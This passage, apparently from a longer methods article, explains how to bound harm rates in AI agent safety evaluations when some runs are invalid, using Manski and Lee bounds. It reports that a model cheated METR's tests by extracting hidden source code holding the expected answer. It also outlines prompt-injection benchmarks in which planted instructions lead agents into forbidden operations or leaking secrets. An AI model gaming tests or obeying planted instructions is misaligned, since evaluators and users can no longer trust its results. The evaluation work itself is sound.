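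During the second round of attempts, the provider's rate limits (caps on how many requests a customer may send) stopped many runs before the agent had a fair try. Agarwal and Jain then set a fixed rule for the recovery runs. They would keep every fair result from the original round and otherwise use the earliest fair result. Using the earliest one prevents researchers from rerunning an attempt until they like the answer. When one task kept failing because the provider's connection broke, they counted it as a failure instead of trying again. They also published a record of every candidate run and their decision about it.

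The researchers set the rule after the rate limits had struck but before the recovery runs, so they already knew which runs they would have to replace. They replaced 125 of the 150 attempts in the second round. The condition without any added instructions kept 25 of its 30 original results, while the other four kept none. The conditions therefore ran at different times, and a change in the provider's service in between could affect the comparison. Agarwal and Jain co-founded the company that develops the software they tested, which makes the published record of decisions more valuable.

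The experiment measured task success, but the rule would also suit a harm evaluation, as long as "before a fair try" means before the agent acted. A rate limit can interrupt a run partway through, however, and an agent that sends more requests is more likely to hit it. Replacing the interrupted runs would favour short runs, which would bias the harm rate again if harmful runs tend to be longer.

### Counting unresolved runs as harmless

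Some evaluators keep every planned run in the denominator and count the unresolved ones as zero. This gives h/N, which equals r p₁, so the error is

r p₁ − θ = −(1 − r) p₀.

The error is never positive, so this convention can only understate harm.

*MMSKILLRISK* (2026) uses this convention. The benchmark hides malicious instructions in the teaching images of agent skills, for example as a chart annotation or an interface label. Each of nine combinations of model and harness runs the same 108 cases. A language model judges whether the agent submitted the forbidden operation to a tool. Submission counts as a successful attack even if the operation is blocked.

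The judge can return "success", "failure", "unverified" or "not applicable". "Unverified" covers interrupted runs and incomplete records that show no forbidden operation. An interrupted run still counts as a success if the records show that the agent had already submitted the operation. "Not applicable" means that the attack's trigger was absent. Only "success" adds to the numerator of the attack success rate, and all 108 cases stay in the denominator. Unobserved and undefined outcomes therefore count as zero, just as confirmed failures do. The paper cautions that a zero from an unresolved judgment does not confirm that the attack failed.

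The overall attack success rate of 43.1% (419 of 972 runs) is correct as the rate at which the judge confirmed an attack, but it is a minimum for how often attacks succeeded by the judge's criteria. Unresolved runs matter more when comparing individual agents. In the Claude Code harness, the confirmed rate was 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 17.6% for Kimi-K3, a difference of six runs out of 108. If six unresolved runs were in fact successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, that would be enough to close the gap.

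Jin and colleagues apply the same convention to runs that the provider's filter halted, recording them as "attack not observed". They saw such halts only with GPT-5.5 in Codex, and only in the group of 26 cases that tamper with the software environment. Attacks in this group succeeded three times against GPT-5.5 and eight times against GPT-5.4 in the same harness. Part of that difference may be due to the filter rather than the model.

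### Leaving unresolved cases out

SkillSafetyBench also reports how often attacks succeed when the agent completes the user's task. The task score determines which cases belong in the denominator of this rate, but it may be missing. SkillSafetyBench excludes cases without a score and reports them separately. With GPT-5.5 in Codex, the agent fully completed 66 tasks, and the attack succeeded in 23 of them (34.8%).

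Only cases with a full score enter this denominator, so leaving out a case with no score has the same effect as assuming the agent failed the task. Suppose six cases had no score but the agent completed the task in all of them. The rate would be 29/72, or 40.3%, if all six attacks had succeeded, and 23/72, or 31.9%, if none had. A separate program checks whether the attack worked, so evaluators may well know the attack outcome in these cases. They could then calculate the rate with and without these cases to show how much the missing scores matter.

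### Disputed outcomes

Evaluators may have complete records of a run and still disagree about how to count it. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

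METR calculated the time horizon in three ways, and Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, gives the results:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours) |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating runs removed the data for several long tasks, which the Transformer news article *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes as some of the most informative. The time horizon depends on where the model's success rate falls to 50%. For a strong model, that happens among the long tasks, so losing their data leaves the estimate very uncertain.

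METR could see what the model had done in these runs. The dispute was over whether a solution obtained by cheating should count as a success, which depends on the estimand. Counting cheating as failure measures what the model achieves within the rules, while counting it as success measures how often the model gets a passing result by any means. The choice depends on which of these a reader wants to know, so rerunning the tasks or recovering more logs would not settle it.

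Discarding the disputed runs leaves missing data. The estimate then relies on the assumption that, without cheating, the model would have succeeded on those attempts about as often as it did on comparable ones. That is doubtful if the model cheats mainly when it can't solve a task honestly. METR believes that the wording of the harness's prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the amount of missing data may also depend on the test setup.

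In a harm evaluation, the equivalent dispute might be over whether a run is harmful if the agent deleted a file and then restored it. Evaluators can report one harm rate that counts such runs as harmful and another that does not, but they should not count these runs in m.

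## Upper and lower bounds on one harm rate

Evaluators who drop invalid runs, retry them or count them as harmless are in effect assuming a value for p₀, the harm rate among those runs. They can avoid this assumption by calculating the overall harm rate at the lowest and highest possible values of p₀.

Since p₀ is a share, it lies between 0 and 1. Putting those two values into the formula θ = r p₁ + (1 − r) p₀ gives

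r p₁ ≤ θ ≤ r p₁ + (1 − r).

In terms of counts, r p₁ is h/N and 1 − r is m/N, so the missing-outcome bounds are

h/N ≤ θ ≤ (h + m)/N.

In the 200-run example, if all 40 invalid runs were harmless, 12 of the 200 runs were harmful, or 6%. If all 40 were harmful, 52 were harmful in total, or 26%. The harm rate is therefore between 6% and 26%, whatever made the runs fail.

The valid-only rate always falls inside the bounds. It exceeds the lower bound by p₁ − r p₁ = (1 − r)p₁, and the bounds are 1 − r apart, so it lies a fraction p₁ of the way up. In the example, the valid-only rate of 7.5% lies 7.5% of the way from 6% to 26%. When recorded harm is rare, the valid-only rate is therefore close to the lower bound, the most favourable figure consistent with the data.

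### Why the data allow no narrower range

Bounds are sharp if every value between them is compatible with the data and the stated assumptions. To prove these bounds are sharp, suppose k of the 40 invalid runs were harmful, where k is any whole number from 0 to 40. The evaluators would still have recorded 12 harmful runs, 148 harmless ones and 40 without an outcome. The harm rate would be (12 + k)/200, which ranges from 6% when k = 0 to 26% when k = 40. A narrower range would exclude at least one of these 41 rates, all of which fit the records equally well. For long-run rates, p₀ can take any value from 0 to 1, so θ can take any value between the bounds.

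Sharp bounds can still include implausible values. The harm rate would be 26% only if the missing outcome were harm in all 40 failed runs, and the bounds don't show how likely that is. Narrowing the bounds requires more evidence or an assumption about the invalid runs.

Splitting the runs into groups does not narrow the overall bounds. In the earlier example with short and long tasks, all the short runs were valid, so their harm rate is exactly 3%. The 100 long runs included nine harmful and 40 invalid ones, so their rate is between 9% and 49%. Averaging the two groups gives 6% to 26% again. But the split shows that all the uncertainty comes from the long tasks, so the evaluators know to look for lost records there.

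### Width and sample size

The width of the bounds is

(h + m)/N − h/N = m/N = 1 − r,

which is the share of invalid runs. The number of harmful runs cancels out. Like the error in the valid-only rate, the width stays the same if evaluators add runs that fail at the same rate.

An election poll shows how wide these bounds can be when most outcomes are missing. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, examined a national poll in which callers tried to reach more than 113,000 voters and interviewed 1,532, a response rate of about 1.4%. Among respondents who named one of the two main candidates, 54.4% chose Donald Trump. The pollsters reported a margin of sampling error of 2.8 percentage points. If nothing is known about nonrespondents' preferences, the bounds on Trump's share run from about 0.7% to 99.4%. Interviewing more people at the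 same response rate would reduce the sampling error but would not narrow these bounds.

Agent evaluations are usually missing far fewer outcomes than that. In Zhou and colleagues' evaluation, the unsafe rate is between 68.0% and 70.0%, depending on how the inconclusive runs are counted. A two-point gap hardly matters for a rate near 70%, but it would matter a great deal to evaluators trying to show that harm occurs in under 1% of runs.

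The formula also gives the number of failures an evaluation can afford. To keep the upper bound below a limit c, the number of invalid runs must satisfy

m < cN − h.

With 200 planned runs, 12 of them recorded as harmful, the upper bound stays below 10% only if fewer than eight runs are invalid. If no harm is recorded, the upper bound equals the share of invalid runs, so three invalid runs out of 300 put it at 1%.

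For readers who still want a single number, Dominitz and Manski show that the midpoint of the bounds has the smallest possible worst-case error, ignoring sampling error. In the 200-run example, the midpoint is 16%, which is off by at most 10 points, while the valid-only rate of 7.5% could be 18.5 points too low. But the midpoint is a poor guess at the likely harm rate, because it counts half of the invalid runs as harmful when only 7.5% of the valid ones were. An agent with no recorded harm and 40 invalid runs out of 200 would have a midpoint of 10% solely because of its invalid runs.

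### Manski's bounds

Bounds in this form come from the econometrician Charles Manski. Survey statisticians had considered the same interval for yes-or-no questions in the 1970s, but they warned that it could be too wide to be much use. Manski (1988) derived bounds for the average of any outcome with known limits and argued that they were more informative than economists assumed. That discussion paper, *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, became a journal article in 1989.

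Manski's example was a survey of homeless people in Minneapolis. Researchers interviewed a random sample in December 1985 and tried to find the same people six months later to see whether they had a home. They located 64 of the 106 men, and 21 of those 64 had a home. Manski's bounds for the men are therefore 21/106 and 63/106, or 20% and 59%. The researchers located only 14 of the 31 women, and three of those 14 had a home, so the bounds for the women are 10% and 65%. The bounds hold whether people who find a home are easier or harder to locate than people who do not.

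Manski's *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects*, a 1989 working paper published in a journal in 1990, applied the approach to treatment effects. Nobody observes how a treated person would have fared without treatment, so even a study that loses no records has missing outcomes. In 2000, Joel Horowitz and Manski extended the bounds to randomized experiments in which some participants' outcomes and background data are missing, and proved that the new bounds are sharp.

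### Severity scores

Manski's general formula also covers evaluations that score how severe each harm is. Suppose the scale runs from K₀ to K₁ and the average score among valid runs is s₁. The average over all planned runs then lies between

r s₁ + (1 − r)K₀ and r s₁ + (1 − r)K₁.

The width of the bounds is (K₁ − K₀)(1 − r), which is the length of the scale times the share of invalid runs. A harm rate is the special case in which K₀ is 0 and K₁ is 1.

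Suppose evaluators in the 200-run example score severity from 0 to 10, the 12 harmful runs average 6, and harmless runs score 0. The recorded scores add up to 72. The average over all 200 runs is then between 72/200, or 0.36, if all 40 invalid runs would have scored 0, and 472/200, or 2.36, if they would all have scored 10.

The limits may differ from task to task. If the 40 invalid runs all came from tasks where the worst possible score was 4, the upper bound falls to 232/200, or 1.16. That limit has to come from the task's design, such as the agent's permissions. The highest score among the valid runs can't serve as the limit, because the invalid runs may have been worse.

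The average of an outcome with no upper limit, such as money lost, has no upper bound if even one run is invalid. Evaluators can still bound the share of runs that lost more than $1,000, because each run either lost more than that or did not. Manski suggests the same approach for wages.

### Averages over tasks

Many evaluations calculate a harm rate for each task and then average these rates, so that every task has equal weight. To bound this average, evaluators calculate a lower bound for each task by counting its invalid runs as harmless and an upper bound by counting them as harmful. They then average the lower bounds and the upper bounds separately. The gap between the two averages equals the average of the tasks' shares of invalid runs.

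If all tasks have the same number of planned runs, this gives the same bounds as pooling the runs. Otherwise the two can differ considerably. Suppose one task has ten valid runs, one of them harmful, and a second task has one harmless run and one invalid run:

| | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| First task | 10% | 10% |
| Second task | 0% | 50% |
| Average of the two tasks | 5% | 30% |
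| All 12 runs pooled | 8.3% | 16.7% |

The single invalid run has a weight of 1/12 in the pooled rate but 1/4 in the task average. If every run of a task is invalid, the bounds on that task's harm rate are 0% and 100%, and the task must stay in the average. An average over only the valid runs would leave the task out without showing that it was missing.

Other evaluations count a task as harmful if any of its attempts causes harm. A task is then undecided only if it has at least one invalid attempt and no recorded harm, so the width of the bounds depends on how the invalid runs are distributed across tasks, not just on their share. Suppose the 200 runs are four attempts at each of 50 tasks. If the 40 invalid runs are all the attempts at ten tasks, those ten are undecided, and the bounds are 20 points wide. If there is one invalid run in each of 40 tasks with no recorded harm, all 40 are undecided,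 and the bounds are 80 points wide.

### Bounds in an 80-run study

Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested combinations of safeguards for a coding agent and published enough counts to calculate bounds for each. Their study had 80 planned runs. In each of five configurations, the agent attempted six attack tasks and two ordinary tasks, twice each, which makes 12 attack runs per configuration.

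The two safeguards were a guard, which checks the agent's tool calls before they run and refers some to a judge model, and a sandbox, which restricts access to files and the network. In the mediated configuration, the harness sends approved requests on the agent's behalf. Of the 80 runs, 68 were valid. In the other 12, all attack runs, the judge returned no usable verdict, and Singh and Srinivasa left the outcome blank.

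| Configuration | Harmful | Valid | Planned | Valid-only rate | Missing-outcome bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 10 | 12 | 12 | 83% | 83% to 83% |
| Guard alone | 4 | 8 | 12 | 50% | 33% to 67% |
| Sandbox alone | 0 | 12 | 12 | 0% | 0% to 0% |
| Guard and sandbox | 0 | 9 | 12 | 0% | 0% to 25% |
| Guard and sandbox, mediated | 2 | 7 | 12 | 29% | 17% to 58% |

Singh and Srinivasa state the three upper bounds that differ from the observed counts (8/12, 3/12 and 7/12) but treat the counts of valid runs as their main record. The bounds add most to the two zeros in the table. The sandbox alone and the guard with the sandbox both have a valid-only rate of 0%, but in the second case three runs have no outcome and up to a quarter of the runs could have been harmful. (With only 12 runs per configuration, there is also a good deal of chance error, which the bounds leave out.)

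The valid runs, which Singh and Srinivasa call selective, are probably not typical of all the runs, because the guard sends its judge only the tool calls that its scanner has flagged. Every run with a judge error therefore contained a flagged call. Dropping these runs is hard to defend, but a flagged call does not establish that a run would have ended in harm.

Whether the 12 outcomes are missing depends on the estimand. When the judge failed, the guard blocked the call. Someone who planned to use the same guard with the same fault could treat the state at the end of each run as its outcome. Singh and Srinivasa left the outcomes blank, even after a replay of the failed judge calls, because their scoring rules require a working guard.

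The number of planned runs should come from the schedule, because a log may omit runs that never started. Another of Singh and Srinivasa's comparisons was interrupted after 12 completed runs, with one run unscored and 11 not yet attempted. Counting from the schedule gives 12 missing outcomes out of 24 and bounds 50 percentage points wide, whereas counting only the 13 runs that had started gives one missing outcome and bounds about eight points wide. The researchers kept this attempt separate from the completed comparison of 24 runs.

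### Undetected harm in valid runs

Missing-outcome bounds assume that every recorded outcome is correct. If the detector misses a harm, the run counts as valid and harmless, so it adds nothing to m or to the width of the bounds.

This happened in a separate study of 72 runs by Singh and Srinivasa. With a guard alone, their detector found harm in two of six attack runs. All six had an outcome, so the lower and upper bounds would both have been 33%. A later check of the saved records found two more harmful runs, which doubled the rate to 67%. The same check raised the count in the configuration without safeguards from five to six out of six.

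If the detector missed u harms among the valid runs and raised f false alarms, the bounds become

(h + u − f)/N ≤ θ ≤ (h + u − f + m)/N.

Errors in the valid runs therefore move both bounds by the same amount and leave the width unchanged. Suppose the detector in the 200-run example catches 80% of harms and has no false alarms. With 12 harms recorded, the evaluators would estimate about 15 actual harms among the valid runs, and the bounds would rise from 6% and 26% to 7.5% and 27.5%. If the evaluators knew nothing about how many harms the detector misses, all 148 runs recorded as harmless could have been harmful, and the upper bound would be 100%.

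Evaluators can make their bounds misleadingly narrow by scoring runs on incomplete evidence. If a log is missing and they record the run as harmless because the remaining files show nothing wrong, m falls by one, and the true harm rate may lie above the narrower bounds. In the 80-run study, the scoring program returns no outcome if the log of received requests or either list of files is missing. This rule can produce more invalid runs and wider bounds, but it avoids counting runs as harmless when evidence of harm could be missing.

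## Bounds on the difference between two models or safeguards

Most evaluations compare the harm rates of two models, or of one agent with and without a safeguard. Invalid runs on either side can change the difference between the rates, so that difference needs its own bounds.

Suppose agent A's harm rate lies between L_A and U_A and agent B's between L_B and U_B, where each pair is the missing-outcome bounds for that agent. The difference between A's rate and B's is smallest if all of A's invalid runs were harmless and all of B's were harmful. It is largest if the reverse is true. The bounds are therefore

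L_A − U_B ≤ θ_A − θ_B ≤ U_A − L_B.

Their width is

(U_A − L_A) + (U_B − L_B) = (1 − r_A) + (1 − r_B),

which is the sum of the two agents' shares of invalid runs. The bounds are sharp, because nothing in the data ties A's missing outcomes to B's and every combination of the two is possible.

Suppose evaluators give a second agent 200 planned runs, of which 30 are harmful, 160 harmless and 10 invalid. Its harm rate is between 15% and 20%. The agent in the 200-run example has a harm rate between 6% and 26%, so its rate minus the second agent's is between 6 − 20 = −14 and 26 − 15 = +11 percentage points. The width of this range, 25 points, is the sum of the two agents' shares of invalid runs, 20% and 5%. Among valid runs, the first agent's harm rate is about half the second's (7.5% against 15.8%), but its rate across all planned runs could still be higher.

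Counting every invalid run as harmless for both agents, then every one as harmful for both, and checking whether the ranking changes does not cover the full range of possible differences. In this example, the two calculations give −9 and +6 points, which misses part of the range at each end. The check is useless if both agents have the same share of invalid runs, because the two calculations then give the same difference. The result looks robust even if half of all the runs are missing.

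### When the data settle the ranking

B is certainly safer than A on the planned runs if L_A is greater than U_B. When both agents have the same number of planned runs, this condition is

h_A > h_B + m_B.

A's invalid runs do not appear in this condition because the worst case for the claim that B is safer already counts them as harmless. Evaluators who want to support that claim should therefore try to recover B's missing outcomes first. In the example above, the agent with 12 recorded harms and 40 invalid runs would need fewer than 18 invalid runs to be certainly safer than the agent with 30 recorded harms.

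The 80-run study by Singh and Srinivasa has enough counts to apply this test to its safeguards. The last column of this table gives the first configuration's harmful runs minus those of the configuration it is compared with:

| Configuration | Compared with | Valid-only rates | Difference in harmful runs, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | No restriction | 50% and 83% | −6 to −2 |
| Guard and sandbox, mediated | No restriction | 29% and 83% | −8 to −3 |
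| Guard and sandbox | Guard alone | 0% and 50% | −8 to −1 |
| Guard and sandbox, mediated | Guard alone | 29% and 50% | −6 to +3 |
| Guard and sandbox, mediated | Guard and sandbox | 29% and 0% | −1 to +7 |

The mediated configuration had at least three fewer harmful runs than the unrestricted one, a reduction of at least 25 percentage points, whatever happened in its five invalid runs. It could rank above or below the guard alone, although its harm rate among valid runs was 21 percentage points lower. Adding the sandbox to the guard prevented harm in at least one run.

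The comparison in the last row is undecided by a margin of one run, and results for individual tasks help to interpret it. Both recorded harms in the mediated configuration came from a task in which the agent sends out a secret in encoded form. The judge was never called in those runs, so its failures could not have affected them. No secret got out on that task in the same sandbox without mediation. Mediation therefore did allow harm on that task, and the doubt about the overall ranking comes from the other five tasks.

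These statements cover only the 12 attack runs in each configuration, and chance error could still reverse a ranking that the missing outcomes cannot.

### Paired runs

When two agents, A and B, attempt the same tasks from the same starting points, evaluators can subtract B's outcome from A's within each pair. The result is −1, 0 or +1, and the average over all pairs is the difference in harm rates. If A's run was harmful and B's is invalid, the pair contributes 0 or +1. If A's run was harmless and B's is invalid, it contributes −1 or 0. If both runs are invalid, it contributes −1, 0 or +1. Averaging the lowest and highest possible values over all pairs gives the same bounds as before, so pairing does not narrow them, though it usually reduces chance error.

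Many researchers drop incomplete pairs instead. Some methodologists claim that this protects against bias, while others claim that it makes bias worse. *Revisiting the Analysis of Matched-Pair and Stratified Experiments* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2022) works out what each approach estimates. Keeping every observed unit gives the difference between the two groups' averages among units with an outcome. If failures are unrelated to outcomes among units of the same type, dropping incomplete pairs gives a weighted average in which each type counts in proportion to the chance that both members of its pair have an outcome.

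Suppose half the tasks are short and half are long. On short tasks, all runs are valid and agents A and B have the same harm rate. On long tasks, each agent's runs are valid half the time, and A's harm rate is 20 points higher than B's. The true average difference is 10 points. Both runs on a long task are valid only a quarter of the time, so if evaluators drop incomplete pairs, long tasks make up 0.25/1.25, or 20%, of the remaining pairs, and the estimated difference is 4 points. If evaluators keep all valid runs, long tasks get a weight of one third and the estimate is 6.7 points, which is closer but still too low.

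Even a few missing outcomes can noticeably change an estimate. In data from one field experiment with average attrition of 1.4%, Bai and colleagues found that estimates that kept incomplete pairs differed from those that dropped them by 13.8% on average.

### Failure rates that depend on the condition

Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, measured how often an agent on a mock shopping site selects a particular product, with and without an attack that promotes it. Some runs ended without a clear choice, with the agent describing a product without naming it, clicking on a filter or scrolling. The agent could have picked the promoted product a few steps later if the evaluation had continued.

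For the model Kimi-VL in one prompt setting, 23.4% of clean runs (those without the attack) were invalid, against 5.8% of attacked runs. Among valid runs, the agent selected the product 17.3% of the time in clean runs and 96.5% of the time under attack. The published rates give these bounds:

- clean: 0.766 × 17.3% = 13.3%, up to 13.3% + 23.4% = 36.7%;
- attacked: 0.942 × 96.5% = 90.9%, up to 90.9% + 5.8% = 96.7%.

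The paper's own bounds are 14.4% to 37.9% and 91.0% to 96.8%. The small discrepancy is probably because the published rates are averages over 40 products, and multiplying two averages generally gives a different result from multiplying the rates for each product and then averaging. By either calculation, the attack raises the selection rate by at least 53 percentage points.

The paper gives bounds for four models in three settings each. In eight of these 12 combinations, at most 3.3% of runs were invalid in either condition. The other four are:

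| Model and setting | Invalid, clean | Invalid, attacked | Bounds, clean | Bounds, attacked | Smallest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL, ReAct-S | 23.4% | 5.8% | 14.4% to 37.9% | 91.0% to 96.8% | 53 points |
| EvoCUA, Action | 15.4% | 7.8% | 16.6% to 31.9% | 59.8% to 67.5% | 28 points |
| EvoCUA, ReAct-F | 22.3% | 14.4% | 16.5% to 38.8% | 65.7% to 80.1% | 27 points |
| EvoCUA, ReAct-S | 38.4% | 30.0% | 12.5% to 50.9% | 51.0% to 81.0% | 0.1 points |

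Seip and Hein report that the attack exceeds the clean baseline by at least 26.9 points in twelve combinations, with EvoCUA in the ReAct-S setting as an exception. Their table of bounds has only 12 rows including the exception, so the minimum holds for eleven. For EvoCUA in ReAct-S, the valid-only rates differ by 49 points, but the bounds on the difference run from 0.1 to 68.5. The lower bound is technically above zero, but chance error is far larger than 0.1 points, and Seip and Hein rightly call these bounds uninformative.

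A smaller true difference is harder to establish with the same invalid runs. The paper also gives bounds for a rival attack, which has a lower valid-only rate in all 12 combinations. In ten of them, the two attacks' bounds do not overlap, so the ranking holds whatever the missing outcomes were. The ranking is unresolved in the other two, both for EvoCUA, where the bounds overlap widely in ReAct-S and by 0.3 points in ReAct-F.

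### One missing outcome in 720

When very few outcomes are missing, evaluators can report the comparison under every possible value of the missing outcomes. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *The Organization of Inference*, tested whether a coding agent solves more tasks when it first makes a plan. They ran three workflows 240 times each. The agent started work directly in the first, planned without seeing the problem description in the second, and planned with the description in the third. One of the 720 runs produced no outcome because the agent requested a tool it was not allowed to use while planning, and retries did not help.

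The agent solved 70 of 240 tasks when it planned without the description. With the description, it solved 109 of the 239 tasks that had an outcome, and one run was missing. If the missing run was a failure, seeing the description raised the success rate by 39/240, or 16.25 points (95% confidence interval 7.1 to 25.4). If it was a success, the gain was 40/240, or 16.67 points (7.9 to 25.8). The width between these bounds is 1/240, or about 0.42 points, which equals the sum of the invalid shares in the two conditions. Both confidence intervals are above zero, so the conclusion that the description raised the success rate does not depend on the missing run.

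The missing outcome matters slightly more in the comparison between planning with the description and starting directly. The estimate is −10.0 or −9.6 points, depending on how the missing outcome is filled in, and the confidence interval ends exactly at zero in one case and at +0.4 in the other. If a reader judged the result only by whether the interval crosses zero, the conclusion would depend on that single run.

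After the runs had stopped, but before looking at the differences between workflows, Zhang and colleagues decided that a conclusion must hold under both completions. They also downgraded the results to supporting evidence because their protocol had required every outcome.

### Rankings and correlations

Benchmarks often rank many models, and each pair of models has its own difference to bound. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran up to 22 models on four agent-safety benchmarks. On InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent resists instructions planted in the material it reads, the share of valid outputs ranged from 38.7% to 100% across models. Models that scored higher on general-knowledge tests tended to produce more valid outputs.

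GPT-4.1-nano resisted the planted instructions in 94.0% of its valid outputs, and o3-mini in 87.3%. All of o3-mini's outputs were valid, but 52 of GPT-4.1-nano's 300 were not. GPT-4.1-nano's rate across all 300 outputs could therefore be anywhere from 77.7% to 95.0%, so either model could be more resistant. The published bounds determine the order in 132 of the 231 pairs of models. In the other 99, the invalid outputs could reverse the order or produce a tie.

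The same approach works for statistics other than a difference. Wang and colleagues measured how closely scores on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, track safety on a separate test of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). After adjusting for general knowledge, they found a rank correlation of +0.725 across 19 models. Two more models had no usable AgentHarm score, so the researchers recalculated the correlation for all 10,201 pairs of possible scores from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. It stayed between +0.456 and +0.784. They needed a grid because a correlation, unlike a harm rate, can reach its extremes when a missing value is between its minimum and maximum.

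The confidence interval was less stable. Models from the same developer tend to resemble each other, so Wang and colleagues computed the interval by resampling developers instead of individual models. Without the two missing models, the interval runs from +0.175 to +0.975. If both had a safety score of 0.90, it runs from −0.215 to +0.905. The missing scores cannot make the correlation negative in this set of models, but they can widen the interval to include zero, which would remove the evidence that the correlation is positive among other developers' models.

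### Lee's bounds for runs valid with both agents

Worst-case bounds on a difference combine the uncertainty from two sets of invalid runs, so they are often too wide to support a conclusion. A narrower alternative is to compare only part of the runs, using an approach the economist David Lee proposed in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (2009). Lee studied the Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people. A randomized trial had assigned applicants to the programme or to a control group, but only employed people have wages, and the programme also affected who was employed. Lee therefore bounded its effect on the wages of people who would have been employed with or without the programme.

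When comparing agents A and B, each planned run belongs to one of four groups, called principal strata, based on whether it would be valid with both agents, with A only, with B only, or with neither. Lee's target is the difference in harm rates within the first group, the always-valid runs.

The method assumes monotonicity, which means that if A has the larger share of valid runs, every run that is valid with B would also be valid with A. All of B's valid runs are then always-valid, so their harm rate needs no adjustment. A's valid runs are a mixture of always-valid runs and runs that would have failed with B.

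Suppose 90% of A's runs and 60% of B's are valid, and 30% of A's valid runs are harmful. For every 100 planned runs per agent, A has 90 valid runs, 27 of them harmful. Of these 90 runs, 60 are always-valid and the other 30 would have failed with B, but the data do not show which 30. A's harm rate among the always-valid runs could therefore be anywhere from 0%, if those 30 include all 27 harmful runs, to 45% (27/60), if they include none.

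In general, let q = r_B/r_A be the share of A's valid runs that are always-valid, and p_A the harm rate among A's valid runs. The bounds are

max(0, (p_A − (1 − q))/q) and min(1, p_A/q).

For wages, the equivalent step is to trim the highest or lowest wages from the group with the higher employment rate until the groups' rates match. Lee proves that no tighter bounds are possible under these assumptions. Ninety weeks after the trial began, wages were missing for about 54% of people, yet his bounds put the programme's effect on wages between 4.2% and 4.3%. After four years, the results ruled out only effects below −3.7% or above 11.2%. For comparison, he reports worst-case bounds of −75% to +80%.

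The gain can be much smaller for harm rates. If 20% of B's valid runs in the example were harmful, Lee's bounds on the difference between A and B would run from −20 to +25 points, compared with −25 to +25 for the worst-case bounds over all planned runs. The width of Lee's bounds depends on the gap between the two agents' shares of valid runs, which is large here. If both agents had 80% valid runs, no trimming would be needed, and the valid-only difference would be exactly right for the always-valid runs. The worst-case bounds would still be 40 points wide. But monotonicity would then imply that the same runs fail with both agents.

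Splitting the runs by task can narrow Lee's bounds, as *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) explains, but it cannot narrow worst-case bounds on the overall rate. Suppose 50 of each agent's 100 runs are on short tasks, where every run is valid and seven of A's are harmful. On long tasks, A has 40 valid runs, 20 of them harmful, and B has ten valid runs. The totals are the same as before. All 50 of A's short runs are always-valid, so all seven harmful ones count. Ten of A's 40 valid long runs are always-valid, and anywhere from zero to ten of those could be harmful. A's harm rate among its always-valid runs is therefore between 7/60 and 17/60, or about 12% to 28%, compared with 0% to 45% without the split.

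### When monotonicity fails

Monotonicity is easiest to defend when one condition has every source of failure that the other has, plus one more. For example, a guard that consults a judge adds judge errors to an otherwise identical setup. In the 80-run study, all 12 unrestricted runs were valid, so any run that was valid with the guard had a valid unrestricted counterpart. Eight of the runs that used only the guard were valid, and four of those were harmful. These eight form the always-valid group, meaning the runs that are valid under both conditions. Ten of the 12 unrestricted runs were harmful, so between six and eight of the group's unrestricted counterparts were harmful. The group's harm rate is therefore 75% to 100% without restrictions and 50% with the guard, a reduction of 25 to 50 percentage points.

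That estimate leaves out the runs in which the guard flagged a call and the judge then failed. Lee's study loses nothing by leaving out people without jobs, because they have no wage to compare. But a run that would have ended in harm had the judge worked does have an outcome of interest. The worst-case bounds, a reduction of 17 to 50 points, cover all 12 runs and are therefore more useful for deciding whether to install the guard.

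Monotonicity usually fails when the comparison is between two different models. One may be slow and run out of time on long tasks, while the other is fast but sometimes writes output that the harness cannot parse. Each then has valid runs on tasks where the other's runs are invalid. Random provider errors have the same effect, since they can invalidate A's run on a task but not B's. Even a single change to the environment can raise the share of valid runs in one setting and lower it in another. In the experiments by Seip and Hein, the attack raised this share for Kimi-VL from 76.6% to 94.2% in one setting and lowered it from 99.6% to 96.7% in another.

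Small violations of monotonicity can make Lee's bounds wrong. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) constructs a case in which monotonicity is only roughly true and the treatment has no effect on the always-observed group. Lee's bounds in that case run from 0.02 to 1.46, which excludes the true effect of zero.

Evaluators can drop the assumption if they allow for every possible size of the always-valid group. *Lee Bounds with a Continuous Treatment in Sample Selection* (2024) shows that the amount to trim in each condition depends on the always-observed (here, always-valid) share divided by that condition's observed share. If 90% of A's runs and 60% of B's are valid, between 50% and 60% must be valid with both agents. At 50%, evaluators have to trim both agents' runs, and the bounds on the difference in the example widen from −20 and +25 points to −24 and +50, which is wider than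 the worst-case bounds over all planned runs.

Lee's method is more useful when the missing outcomes are undefined, as in the tests of phone agents by Chen, Li and colleagues. Gemini-3-Pro carried out 87 attacks in the 130 tasks where it reached the hidden instruction, and MAI-UI-8B carried out 36 in 89. Under monotonicity, Gemini-3-Pro also reached the instruction in all 89 of those tasks. At most 41 of its attacks were in its other 41 tasks, so at least 46 were in the shared 89. Gemini-3-Pro was therefore more vulnerable on the shared tasks by at least 11.2 percentage points, with an attack rate of at least 51.7% compared with 40.4% for MAI-UI-8B.

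Without the monotonicity assumption, the two agents could share as few as 77 tasks, and the difference between them on those tasks could be anywhere from −3 to +69 points. The ranking holds if the agents share at least 80 tasks.

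## Sensitivity analysis between the worst cases

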